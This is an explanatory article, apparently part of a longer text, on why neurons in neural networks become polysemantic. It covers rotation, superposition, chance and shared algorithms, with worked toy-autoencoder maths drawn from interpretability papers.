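# Polysemantic neurons in networks with few parameters: why neurons share features, and how to recognise a shared algorithm

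## What polysemantic neurons are, and four reasons a neuron may respond to many things

A polysemantic neuron is a unit of an artificial neural network that responds to several unrelated properties of the input, while a monosemantic neuron responds to only one. Polysemantic neurons occur in image classifiers and language models, and they complicate interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks arrive at their outputs. For several years the leading explanation was that a network has more properties to represent than it has neurons, so some neurons represent several. This shortage can produce polysemantic neurons, but so can at least three other causes.

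A neuron in a neural network multiplies each number it receives from earlier neurons by a weight (the strength of that connection, which training adjusts), adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed function. One common function is the ReLU, which outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. The output is the neuron's activation. A layer is a set of neurons that work side by side on the same inputs, and its width is the number of neurons in it. Current language models are transformers, which also contain other components. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that "neuron" in these models means a unit in the middle of an MLP, the part of each transformer layer that processes every word position separately.

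### The cat-and-car neuron

The best-known polysemantic neuron is unit 55 of layer mixed4e in InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on a large collection of labelled photographs. *Feature Visualization* (2017) shows images generated to excite this neuron. The method starts from random noise and adjusts the image step by step to raise the neuron's activation. A single image made this way may show only one of the things that excite the neuron, so the researchers generated several at once and rewarded differences between them. The images for unit 55 included cats, foxes and cars. The researchers took this as a sign that neurons are "not necessarily the right semantic units" for understanding a network.

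Three years later, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, described the same neuron as responding to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They rejected the possibility that these have something in common because the generated images showed eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, "not some subtle shared feature".

Cammarata, one of those authors, has since changed position, and says in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers, Cammarata included, misread the standard examples. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest that relays an article in *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata now holds that unit 55 responds to a V shape that cats and cars have in common. If so, the textbook example of a polysemantic neuron may not be polysemantic. However, a V shape would explain the response to cats' faces and the fronts of cars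 more easily than the response to cats' legs. The digest also reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch.

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) describes two other possible examples. A neuron in InceptionV1 seems to respond to dog noses and metal poles, and one in the language model GPT2-Medium responds to commas in lists, to adjectives like "small" and "tired", and to some prepositions. Researchers usually find such neurons by collecting the inputs that activate a neuron most and noticing that they fall into distinct groups. This method shows what the neuron responds to, but not why.

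### Features as directions

To separate the possible causes, we need to describe what a network represents without assuming that neurons are the units of representation. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "contains fur" or "inside a quotation". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) say in *Toy Models of Superposition* that a satisfactory definition is hard to find. This one is loose, which will cause problems later, but it is enough to start with.

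A feature direction is the pattern of activity across a layer's neurons by which the network represents one feature. If feature $i$ has direction $w_i$ and is present to the amount $x_i$, the layer's activity is the sum

$$h = x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2 + \dots$$

To read feature $i$ back, a later neuron can use weights that match its direction. When each direction has length 1, this gives

$$w_i \cdot h = x_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, x_j.$$

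The first term is the value we want. The rest is interference, which is error from other features whose directions overlap with $w_i$. If the directions are perpendicular, every product $w_i \cdot w_j$ is zero and there is no interference. The formula also holds when a direction spans several neurons.

### Rotation: separate features that do not line up with neurons

A layer might have two neurons and two features, fur and metal, each with a value between 0 and 1. If the fur direction is (1, 0) and the metal direction is (0, 1), the first neuron's activity equals the amount of fur and the second's equals the amount of metal. Turning both directions by 45 degrees changes fur to (0.71, 0.71) and metal to (−0.71, 0.71), where 0.71 is $1/\sqrt{2}$ rounded.

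| Input | Neurons, plain | Neurons, rotated | Fur read back | Metal read back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fur only | 1, 0 | 0.71, 0.71 | 1 | 0 |
| metal only | 0, 1 | −0.71, 0.71 | 0 | 1 |
| both | 1, 1 | 0, 1.41 | 1 | 1 |

After the rotation, both neurons respond to both features, but the last two columns are still correct in every row. Adding the two activations and multiplying by 0.71 gives fur, and subtracting the first from the second and multiplying by 0.71 gives metal. The rotation loses no information, and two dimensions are enough for two features. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same 45-degree rotation to show that polysemantic responses depend on the choice of coordinates, whereas overlap between feature directions does not.

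The neuron axes are special rather than arbitrary, however, because each neuron applies its own activation function. Elhage and colleagues call this a privileged basis. If the two rotated neurons have ReLUs, which turn negative values into zero, an input with metal at 1 and no fur gives (0, 0.71), and so does an input with both at 0.5. The layer can no longer distinguish these inputs. Aligning the features with neurons would keep them distinct, so training can favour that arrangement.

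This reason can be weak, though. The confusion arises only because some inputs contain both features. If fur and metal rarely occur together, the lost accuracy is tiny, and random noise in training or an unrelated penalty can easily outweigh it. There is no such pressure where the representation has no activation function of its own, as with the word vectors at the input of a language model.

### Shortage: more features than neurons

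If we add a third feature, glass, to the plain two-neuron layer, its direction must overlap with at least one of the others, because a plane has room for only two perpendicular directions. If glass is at (0.71, 0.71), an input with only glass reads as 0.71 of fur and 0.71 of metal. Rotating all three directions together cannot fix this, because it doesn't change the angles between them.

In superposition, a layer represents features along overlapping directions from which each feature can still be read, so it can represent more features than it has dimensions. In a space of $n$ dimensions, only $n$ directions can be exactly perpendicular, but the number that can be almost perpendicular grows exponentially with $n$, so a wide layer can hold far more features than the two-dimensional case suggests. A later neuron with a threshold can also discard interference too small to reach it. In an example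 from Black and colleagues, neuron A responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and neuron B responds to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. When both are active, a car neuron in the next layer can pass its threshold, while neurons for the other four meanings get too little input to respond. In the first case below, a small autoencoder with more features than dimensions learns overlapping directions during training.

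The word "superposition" entered this literature with a claim about a circuit, meaning a set of neurons and connections that together produce one behaviour. Olah and colleagues found an InceptionV1 neuron that detects cars from windows above and wheels below. They found no equivalent neuron in the next layer, where the car signal went to several neurons that mainly detect dogs. They inferred that this arrangement saved neurons and worked as long as cars and dogs did not appear together. Cammarata now disputes this example too, because no later neuron combines the dog neurons' outputs to recover the car signal, and knows of no other published circuit of the same kind. If Cammarata is right that the car signal is never recovered, the example does not show superposition in the useful sense, even if the dog neurons respond to cars.

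### Chance

Even when a network has a neuron for every feature, some neurons may end up representing two. Training starts from random weights, so two unrelated features can happen to have their strongest connection to the same neuron. Training may then strengthen both connections instead of moving one to another neuron. This is incidental polysemanticity, the subject of the second case. It differs from rotation because the two features' directions overlap, and from shortage because a different random start could have kept them apart without making the network perform worse.

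### A shared algorithm

The last reason is that a neuron may perform one computation that is useful for many different inputs, in which case "polysemantic" is the wrong word. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that contributes to the output "John" both in a passage about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The topics of these passages are about as unrelated as the cats and the cars, but the neuron adds the same thing to the output in both.

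Arithmetic gives a cleaner example. To multiply two numbers, a network can use the identity

$$xy = \tfrac{1}{4}(x+y)^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}(x-y)^2,$$

with some neurons approximating the square of the sum and others the square of the difference. (For 3 and 5 this is 16 minus 1.) Someone who varies $x$ and $y$ one at a time will find neurons that respond to both and may label them polysemantic. There are two quantities and no shortage of room. The neurons mix $x$ and $y$ because the method of multiplying requires it, and one could just as well say that the sum is the feature and that the observer began with the wrong list.

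This is why the loose definition of "feature" matters. Tigges and colleagues point out that whether a neuron counts as monosemantic can depend on what one accepts as a single concept, and that responses which look unrelated may turn out to share a regularity once the computation is clear. Olah and colleagues had earlier counted an InceptionV1 neuron that responds to dog heads facing either way as one real feature that takes several forms. Other cases are harder to classify. Cammarata describes a language-model neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself". Each step is reasonable, but the first and last patterns have no property in common. Cammarata calls this process recursive generalization and thinks it accounts for most of what still looks polysemantic. It is unlikely to account for everything, and Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, accept that some neurons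 are genuinely polysemantic.

These four causes are not the only possible ones. A network could in principle use a dense code like binary notation, in which the unit for the twos digit is on for 2, 3, 6 and 7 and there is no useful direction for each number. Polysemanticity is an observation and superposition is one hypothesis about its cause, though people often use the two words interchangeably. Because other causes can also make neurons polysemantic, finding a polysemantic neuron does not establish superposition. Shi and colleagues add that nobody has measured how much each explanation contributes in a trained model.

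### Five constraints that "sparse" and "small" run together

"Sparse" and "few parameters" can each mean several different things, so neither is a precise explanation of why a network uses the same neuron for several features.

- Feature sparsity is a property of the data: each feature is present in few inputs.
- Activation sparsity is a property of the network: few neurons are active on any one input.
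- Weight sparsity is also a property of the network: most of its weights are zero.
- Small width means few neurons in a layer.
- A small nonzero parameter count means few weights and biases that are not zero. Papers often write this count as the L0 norm of the weights.

A network can have any of these without the others, and their effects on sharing differ. Small width encourages sharing because there aren't enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Feature sparsity makes sharing cause less interference, because sparse features rarely occur together. If two features each occur independently in one input in a hundred, both occur in only one input in ten thousand.

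Weight sparsity can instead make neurons less polysemantic. A neuron that mixes unrelated features needs incoming weights for each of them, and later neurons need extra weights to undo the mixture, so when connections are limited, it can be more efficient for a neuron to have one job. Sparsity also allows more neurons for the same number of nonzero weights. One million nonzero weights can fully connect two layers of 1,000 neurons each, or make 1 percent of the possible connections between two layers of 10,000 neurons each. Both networks are equally small by nonzero parameter count, but the second has ten times as many neurons over which to spread its features.

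Activation sparsity discourages rotation but does little to stop two rare features from sharing a neuron. In the example above, an input with only fur activates one neuron in the plain arrangement and two in the rotated one. Two rare features that share a neuron still activate only one neuron at a time. Researchers estimate activation sparsity by ablation, which means fixing a neuron's activity at zero or at its average to see how much worse the network performs. For instance, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, kept only the most strongly activated neurons on each token (a word or piece of a word), set the rest to zero, and measured how many had to stay for the predictions to remain almost as good. A low number does not imply that many of the weights are zero.

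The cases below vary these constraints separately where possible, because it is easy to mistake a finding about narrow layers for one about small networks in general.

### Why the cause matters

Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, and nobody can consider them one by one. How to handle this problem depends on how the neurons came to have several meanings.

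If the cause is rotation, a change of coordinates will give each feature its own axis. If the cause is shortage, no change of coordinates can do this, because there are more features than axes. Researchers then usually use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express a layer's activity as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, but this means they are studying an approximation of the original network. If the cause is chance, the particular combination of features has no meaning, and a different way of training might avoid it.

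When a neuron responds to many things because they share an algorithm, it is a mistake to split the neuron into separate features. A sparse autoencoder might return one direction for password crackers and another for Gospels. Both labels would fit their inputs, but together they would hide the fact that one step in the network serves both. The main implication of Cammarata's essay is that if the mixtures are mostly an illusion, researchers can study neurons directly, without a sparse autoencoder. They would still have a lot to do. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, another of the sceptics quoted in *Media Monitor*, estimates that less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the best models is currently understood.

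The reason a neuron responds to many things also affects what an intervention will do. Suppose someone ablates a neuron to remove one behaviour and a second behaviour suffers. If the neuron carries two unrelated features, an edit along one feature direction might avoid the second loss. If the neuron performs a step that both behaviours need, any edit that disrupts that step will harm both. Ablation alone gives the same result either way, so distinguishing the two cases takes further tests.

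## Case 1: an autoencoder with more features than dimensions

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrower layer. Elhage and colleagues used a very small one to test whether a shortage of dimensions is enough to make a network put features in superposition. They made up the features themselves, so they knew exactly how many there were and how often each occurred, whereas people can disagree about what the features in a real network are.

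The input is a list of $n$ numbers, one for each feature. Each feature is absent (zero) with a fixed probability, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The hidden layer has only $m$ dimensions, fewer than $n$. A matrix $W$, whose column $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, turns the input $x$ into the hidden activity $h = Wx$. The network then reads each feature back along the same direction, adds a bias and applies a ReLU:

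$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b).$$

Before the bias and the ReLU are applied, each feature's reading is its own value times the squared length of its direction, plus interference from the other features. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to reduce the squared errors $(x_i - x'_i)^2$, each weighted by the feature's importance, which the experimenters choose.

### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case by hand, with two features and a hidden layer of one dimension. Each feature is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, independently of the other.

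One option is to keep the first feature and always output 0 for the second. That output is then wrong by 1 whenever the second feature is present, so the average squared error is $p$.

The other option is to store the first feature with weight +1 and the second with weight −1. The hidden activity is then $h = x_1 - x_2$, and the network reconstructs the features as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$.

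| Features present | $h$ | First read back | Second read back | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| first only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| second only | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Only the last row, where both features occur together, produces an error. It has probability $p^2$, so the average error from sharing is $2p^2$. Dropping a feature causes an error every time that feature occurs, which gives an average error of $p$, so sharing is better whenever $p$ is below 1/2. At $p = 0.01$, the average error is 0.0002 with sharing and 0.01 with dropping, which is fifty times as large. At $p = 0.4$, the errors are 0.32 and 0.4, so sharing hardly helps.

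Shi and colleagues point out that a network that drops a feature can reduce its error by always outputting the feature's average, $p$, instead of 0. Its error is then $p(1-p)$, or 0.24 at $p = 0.4$, which is below the sharing network's 0.32. But the sharing network can use a bias too. If it outputs about 0.31 for both features when $h = 0$, and shortens the two directions so that the other rows of the table stay correct, its error falls to 0.22. Sharing therefore still has a slightly lower error at $p = 0.4$, and the crossover stays at 1/2. At $p = 0.01$ the biases make almost no difference.

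The ReLU is essential because a linear network gains nothing by making the two features share a dimension. A linear readout that gives 1 at $h = 1$ and 0 at $h = 0$ must give −1 at $h = -1$, where only the second feature is present. The best linear estimate of the first feature is $p + h/2$, which leaves half of that feature's variance unexplained no matter how rare the features are. The total error over both features is $p(1-p)$, the same as the error from keeping one feature and guessing the other.

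Elhage and colleagues find the same thing in larger versions of the model. When only one feature is present, any overlap, positive or negative, between its direction and another feature's adds to a linear network's error. With a ReLU, negative overlaps add no error in that situation because the output is cut off at zero. A slightly negative bias can also remove the error from small positive overlaps, though it weakens the outputs for features that are present.

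### Three features in two dimensions

Three features fit in a plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart, for example (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The dot product of any two of these directions is −1/2. If only the first feature is present, with value 1, the outputs before the ReLU are 1, −1/2 and −1/2, and the ReLU turns them into 1, 0 and 0. The autoencoder therefore reconstructs any feature that appears alone exactly, for any positive value.

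Reconstruction is worse when two features are present at once. Each adds 1 to its own reading and subtracts 1/2 from the other's, so both read as 1/2, while the third correctly reads as 0. If all three are present with the value 1, their directions cancel and $h$ is zero, the same as when nothing is present, so no decoder can tell these two inputs apart.

Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) illustrate the problem with colours in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*. If the three directions stand for red, green and blue, then a dark red with the values (1/3, 0, 0) lands on the same point as a salmon pink with (1, 2/3, 2/3), because adding the same amount to all three values does not move the point. If at most two of the three can be present, each point in the plane corresponds to only one colour, but the palette then has no salmon or white.

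For on/off features, the average error of this arrangement is $1.5p^2 + 1.5p^3$. The network could instead give one feature its own dimension and store the other two as +1 and −1, with an average error of $2p^2$. The triangle has the lower error when $p$ is below 1/3. At $p = 0.01$, its error is 0.00015, compared with 0.0002 for the pair and 0.01 for dropping a feature.

No arrangement can get rid of the overlap altogether. For $n$ directions of length 1 in $m$ dimensions,

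$$\sum_{i \neq j} (w_i \cdot w_j)^2 \;\geq\; \frac{n(n-m)}{m}.$$

The bound follows from the matrix $W^\top W$, whose entries are the products $w_i \cdot w_j$. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to $n$. At most $m$ of them are nonzero, so their squares add up to at least $n^2/m$. The sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of the squared entries, and subtracting the $n$ ones on the diagonal gives the bound, $n^2/m - n$. The minimum is 2 for two features in one dimension, 1.5 for three in two, and 7.5 for five in two, and the opposite pair, the triangle and the regular pentagon reach these values. Training therefore cannot reduce the total squared overlap of full-length directions below this limit, but it can make the overlaps negative, where the ReLU removes them, or place them between features that seldom occur together.

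In larger layers, the number of features that can be present at once depends on whether the readout must be correct for every combination. Ivanitskiy and colleagues study on/off features and count the ReLU readout as correct when it is positive for exactly the features that are present. If features occur at random and their directions are spread evenly enough, the readout is correct with high probability for a number of simultaneous features that grows almost in proportion to the width, but that number grows only like the square root of the width if every combination must be read correctly. For 50 evenly spread features in 25 dimensions, their theorem guarantees a correct readout for any three features at once, and they also show a particular set of six that is read correctly.

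### What training finds

Training can produce these arrangements. Elhage and colleagues trained an autoencoder with five features of decreasing importance and two hidden dimensions. When the features were always present, the network represented only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was present in 20 percent of inputs, it represented only the four most important, as two opposite pairs. At 10 percent, it represented all five as a pentagon.

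In a network with 20 features and five dimensions, the less important features began to share dimensions first, and the most important ones did so only as features became even rarer. A network with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved similarly.

To separate the effects of importance and rarity, Elhage and colleagues returned to two features in one dimension. They varied the second feature's importance from a tenth of the first's to ten times as much, and the features' probability of being present from 1 down to 0.01. They trained ten networks at each setting, discarded the worst and averaged the rest. The networks usually dropped the second feature, represented both features in the one dimension, or dropped the first and kept only the second. The boundaries between these outcomes were mostly sharp. The researchers also calculated the error of each arrangement directly, and found that the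 best arrangement changes abruptly where two error curves cross.

In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved a version of this case without biases and found a solution outside the three states. When both features are common and important, both directions can be about +0.71. The hidden dimension then carries the sum of the two features, and which of them is present cannot be recovered from it. McGrath called this the "confused feature" regime. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, who replicated the experiments, reported that the boundaries look quite different with other activation functions.

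Strictly speaking, this model has no polysemantic neurons, because without an activation function the hidden layer's axes have no special status. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained a second version with a ReLU on the hidden layer, which makes its units proper neurons. This version had ten features of decreasing importance and five neurons. Small networks like this often get stuck in poor solutions, so the researchers trained 1,000 for each setting and examined the best.

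When features were present in at least half of inputs, all five neurons were monosemantic. Between about 20 and 50 percent, the three most important features kept a neuron each, while the next three shared the other two neurons through a kind of binary code. At 5 to 8 percent, eight features shared the five neurons and every neuron was polysemantic. At 4 percent or less, each of the ten features corresponded to a different pair of neurons. (Five neurons make exactly ten pairs.)

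This is good evidence that shortage can cause polysemantic neurons, because the number of neurons stayed the same and only the rarity of the features changed. The set-up is somewhat artificial, though, because the hidden ReLU does nothing useful except restrict how the network can store features. When Elhage and colleagues gave the hidden neurons a bias, the network learned biases that kept them all in the range where a ReLU has no effect.

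### Feature capacity

Between having a dimension to itself and having none, a feature can have a fraction of one. Elhage and colleagues call this fraction the feature's dimensionality, and Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, call it capacity:

$$C_i = \frac{|w_i|^4}{\sum_j (w_i \cdot w_j)^2}.$$

The sum includes $j = i$, so a feature whose direction is perpendicular to all the others has a capacity of 1. Overlap with other features increases the denominator, which lowers the capacity. A feature with no direction has a capacity of 0 by convention.

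In an opposite pair, each feature overlaps fully with the other, so $C = 1/(1+1) = 1/2$. In a pentagon, each direction has a product of 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the two features farther away. The squares are 0.095 and 0.655, so

$$C = \frac{1}{1 + 2(0.095) + 2(0.655)} = \frac{1}{2.5} = \frac{2}{5}.$$

The two capacities in the pair add up to 1, and the five in the pentagon add up to 2. In both cases the total equals the number of dimensions, and it can never be more than that. To prove this, let $M = WW^\top$ and assume that the directions span the whole layer, so that $M$ has an inverse. The denominator of $C_i$ equals $w_i^\top M w_i$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

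$$|w_i|^4 \leq (w_i^\top M w_i)(w_i^\top M^{-1} w_i), \quad \text{so} \quad C_i \leq w_i^\top M^{-1} w_i.$$

The sum of the right-hand side over all features is the trace of $M^{-1}WW^\top$. This matrix is the $m \times m$ identity, so the sum is $m$. If the directions span fewer than $m$ dimensions, the same argument gives that smaller number.

Capacity therefore behaves like a fixed total divided among the features. When Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the features' capacities clustered at particular fractions: 1/2 for opposite pairs, 2/3 for triangles, 3/4 for tetrahedra and 2/5 for pentagons. Pairs dominated over a wide range of sparsity. The researchers suspected that this geometry was at least partly specific to their model, and later work has supported them. Capacity also measures only how directions overlap, not how accurately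 the network recovers a feature, which depends on how often the overlapping features occur together.

### How a limited width is divided

Scherlis and colleagues asked how a network should divide its limited capacity among features. Suppose that giving a feature a little more capacity never increases the error. If two features both have fractional capacities, and a bit more capacity would help the first more than the second, then moving a little from the second to the first reduces the total error. So at the best allocation, a little extra capacity must reduce the error by the same amount for every feature with fractional capacity. A feature can have a whole dimension if extra capacity would still reduce the error by more than this amount, and it gets none if even the first bit of capacity would reduce the error by less.

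For sharing to be optimal, each increase in a feature's capacity must also be worth less than the one before. With increasing returns, it is always better to give one feature full capacity before giving any to another, so every feature ends up with a capacity of 0 or 1.

Scherlis and colleagues worked this out exactly for a different small network. Its task is to output a weighted sum of squares, $\sum_i v_i x_i^2$, where $v_i$ is the importance of feature $i$, and its hidden neurons square their inputs instead of applying a ReLU. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The average error is

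$$(k-1)\sum_i (|w_i|^2 - v_i)^2 + 2\sum_{i \neq j} (w_i \cdot w_j)^2.$$

The first part is the loss from representing features too weakly or too strongly, and the second is the loss from overlap. The number $k$ is the kurtosis, the average of $x_i^4$, which is large when a feature is usually near zero and occasionally far from it. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3.

After choosing the best length for each direction, the value of a little extra capacity for feature $i$ is

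$$2\left(\frac{(k-1)\,v_i}{(k-3)\,C_i + 2}\right)^2.$$

This falls as $C_i$ grows only if the kurtosis $k$ is greater than 3, so below that threshold features never share dimensions. Rarer features have higher kurtosis. If a feature is present with probability $p$, and its value is then spread evenly around zero, its kurtosis is $1.8/p$. That is above 3 when $p$ is below 0.6, and it reaches 180 when $p$ is 0.01.

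The formula also gives the effect of cutting the width, which the table below shows for three features with importances of 10, 4 and 1. The kurtosis is 21 in the sparse version, which corresponds to features present in about 9 percent of inputs, and below 3 in the dense version.

| Width | Sparse: important, middling, minor | Dense: important, middling, minor |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
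| 2 | 1, 0.87, 0.13 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 1 | 0.76, 0.24, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |

With sparse features, the first cut in width leaves the most important feature with its own dimension, while the other two share one very unequally. The second cut removes the least important feature, and the remaining two share a dimension. With dense features, each cut removes the least important feature, and the remaining neurons stay monosemantic. So when features are common enough, narrowing a layer removes some of them without making its neurons more polysemantic.

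How features share dimensions depends on the model. When Scherlis and colleagues ran the autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues with six features and three dimensions, some features shared a dimension even when they were orders of magnitude more important than any other. This did not happen with six features and five dimensions, or in the squaring network. Over a large range of settings, capacities in the autoencoder also stayed near 1/2, whereas those in the squaring network changed smoothly. It seems safe to expect less important features to lose capacity first, but the most important ones may not always keep a dimension of their own. These results also describe the best possible allocations, which training may not reach.

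Here "width" means the number of dimensions. Storing two features as +1 and −1 takes two nonzero weights in $W$, and so does giving each feature its own dimension. The triangle needs at least five nonzero weights, while three separate dimensions need only three. Sharing saves dimensions in these examples, but it saves no weights and sometimes uses more. If the number of nonzero parameters were limited and the number of dimensions were not, there would be no reason to share dimensions in this task.

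### Features that occur together

Everything so far assumes that features are independent, but real features often occur in correlated groups. For example, a page that mentions December is more likely than most to mention Christmas.

Elhage and colleagues briefly examined how the arrangement of features depends on whether they occur together. When features never occurred together, the autoencoder tended to put them in opposite directions, which makes sense because that arrangement fails only when both are present. When features always occurred together, it tended to make them perpendicular or, if there was no room, to put them side by side. With even less capacity, it merged them and stored something like their sum.

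In one experiment, six features formed three such pairs in a two-dimensional layer. All six kept separate directions when they were present in up to about 5 percent of inputs. As they became more common, the pairs merged one after another, and all three had merged by the time they were present in 25 percent of inputs.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, argue that the usual picture of interference as noise is incomplete. As an extreme example, suppose that two on/off features always appear together and the hidden layer has one dimension. If both directions are +0.71, each feature contributes 1/2 to its own reading and 1/2 to the other's. Both then read as exactly 1 when present, with interference supplying half of the correct value. Storing the same features as +1 and −1 would fail every time they appeared, because they would cancel out.

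This is consistent with the earlier finding that correlated features tend to be perpendicular. The correlated features of Elhage and colleagues switched on together, but their values varied independently, so one feature's value could not be used to predict the other's and each had to be read out separately. Constructive interference works when a few underlying patterns account for most of the variation in the data.

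Prieto and colleagues first trained autoencoders on 12 artificial features modelled on the months of the year, with neighbouring months tending to occur together. In layers with fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU network arranged the months in a circle, as a linear network would. From six to ten dimensions, it arranged them in opposite pairs, which requires at least six dimensions because each of the six pairs has its own. At 12 dimensions, each month had its own dimension.

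They then used real text, splitting Wikipedia articles into chunks and recording which of 10,000 common words appeared in each, so that every word was an on/off feature. With a hidden layer of 1,000 dimensions, the months again formed a circle, and a linear readout explained 98 percent of their variance. "December" contributed to the reading for "Christmas", while the contributions from all 12 months together nearly cancelled out.

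When given only the word "Beatles", the network barely reproduced it. In real chunks of text, the network explained more than half of the word's variance, and in 81 percent of the chunks that contained the word, the other words improved its reconstruction. The ReLU and a negative bias suppressed false positives when similar words appeared without it. The network therefore relied partly on context to reconstruct the word, and both kinds of interference affected the same feature.

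As a layer narrows, a network can either make independent features share dimensions or drop some of them. With correlated features, it can also lose most of what is specific to a feature and still place it near related ones. In a layer of 200 dimensions, Prieto and colleagues found that words from medicine, astronomy and chemistry formed sensible clusters even though the network reconstructed many of them poorly. A direction that sits in a meaningful place is therefore weak evidence that the network represents that feature accurately. Correlation also complicates the label "polysemantic". If a neuron in such a layer responded to both "December" and "Christmas", the two features would share it because they are related, whereas the independent features in the earlier experiments shared only because they were rare.

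The clusters weakened when the layer grew to 800 dimensions, but came back when the researchers added weight decay, a training penalty on the sum of the squared weights. Their explanation is that filtering out interference needs a direction of about full length for every feature, so the sum of squares is roughly the number of features. Relying on shared patterns needs a sum of squares of only about the number of dimensions.

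*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) also used weight decay to control superposition in a toy model. With little weight decay, almost every feature had a direction of substantial length, and with a lot, the number of such features fell to about the number of dimensions. These results are probably compatible with those of Prieto and colleagues, though they seem at first to conflict. In both, weight decay penalises giving every feature a long direction of its own. A network can respond by dropping features or, if the data allow it, by reconstructing them from other features that occur with them. Prieto and colleagues do not have a full theory of when each mechanism dominates, and their experiments mostly use the same simple autoencoder with matching input and output weights.

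### Storing features and computing with them

The autoencoder models how a network stores features. Its target output is its input, so a good score shows only that the features can be recovered from the narrow layer. In a real network, later neurons usually have to compute something new from the features, such as whether two of them are both present.

Elhage and colleagues trained a network to output the absolute value of each of 100 features, using 40 hidden neurons with ReLUs. The obvious method uses two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative, so 40 neurons would be enough for 20 features. When each feature was present in at least 30 percent of inputs, every neuron served a single feature. At 10 percent, a few neurons were slightly polysemantic, and at 0.1 percent, all were highly polysemantic.

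So a network can do at least some computation with shared neurons. But absolute value treats each feature separately, and the storage results don't show how much width a network needs for computations that combine features. Shi and colleagues report that, for some families of logic tasks, a network needs far more width to compute the answers than a layer needs to store them.

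## Case 2: sharing in networks that have enough neurons

Features can share neurons by chance, even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues show this in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2024). The same group's earlier research report, *Incidental polysemanticity*, demonstrates it with a variant of the autoencoder from Case 1.

This version has $n$ features and $m \ge n$ neurons. It has no biases, and every training input contains exactly one feature, with the value 1. Training adds an L1 penalty on activity to the error, equal to $\lambda$ times the sum of the hidden activations' absolute values. The hidden neurons have no ReLU, so their activations can be negative.

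### How two features settle on one neuron

When only feature $i$ is present, the hidden activity is simply its direction, $w_i$, and the output for any feature $j$ is $\mathrm{ReLU}(w_j \cdot w_i)$. The loss for that input is

$$(1-|w_i|^2)^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot w_j)^2 + \lambda \sum_k |w_{ik}|,$$

where $w_{ik}$ is the weight between feature $i$ and neuron $k$. The three terms are the error in the feature's own output, the interference in the other outputs, and the penalty.

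Without the penalty, lining features up with neurons would have no advantage, because rotating all the directions together leaves the first two terms unchanged. The penalty makes some rotations better than others. For a direction of length 1, the penalty is $\lambda$ if the direction lies along one neuron and $1.41\lambda$ if it is split equally between two.

At the start of training, every feature has a small random weight to every neuron. The pressure to give the direction a length of 1 increases each weight in proportion to its size, while the penalty shrinks all nonzero weights at the same rate. Large weights therefore grow and small ones disappear. Once the direction's length is changing only slowly, the dividing line is at about

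$$\frac{\sum_k w_{ik}^2}{\sum_k |w_{ik}|}.$$

If a feature has weights of 0.8 and 0.6 on two neurons, the line is at 1/1.4, or 0.71, so the first weight grows and the second shrinks. By the time the second has fallen to 0.3, the line has risen to about 0.8. In the end the feature has only one nonzero weight, usually the one that was largest at the start. This takes time proportional to $1/\lambda$, so it is slower with a weaker penalty.

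Two features may have their largest weights on the same neuron. If the weights have the same sign, $w_i \cdot w_j$ is positive and each feature shows up in the other's output. Training shrinks both weights until at least one reaches zero, and the feature that loses its weight has to move to another neuron. If the weights have opposite signs, the product is negative and the output ReLU sets it to zero, so there is no error and training does nothing to separate the features. One ends up with a weight of +1 and the other with −1, the same opposite-sign pair as in Case 1, except that here there are unused neurons. The loss is the same as if each feature had its own neuron.

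The penalty therefore removes most of the mixing that a rotated layer would have, but it also makes each feature depend on a single neuron, which another feature may happen to use as well.

### How many shared neurons to expect

The number of collisions can be estimated as in the birthday problem, with features as people and neurons as days. Two features have their largest weights on the same neuron with probability $1/m$, and those weights have opposite signs half the time. There are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of features, so the expected number of shared neurons is

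$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2} \cdot \frac{1}{2m} \approx \frac{n^2}{4m}.$$

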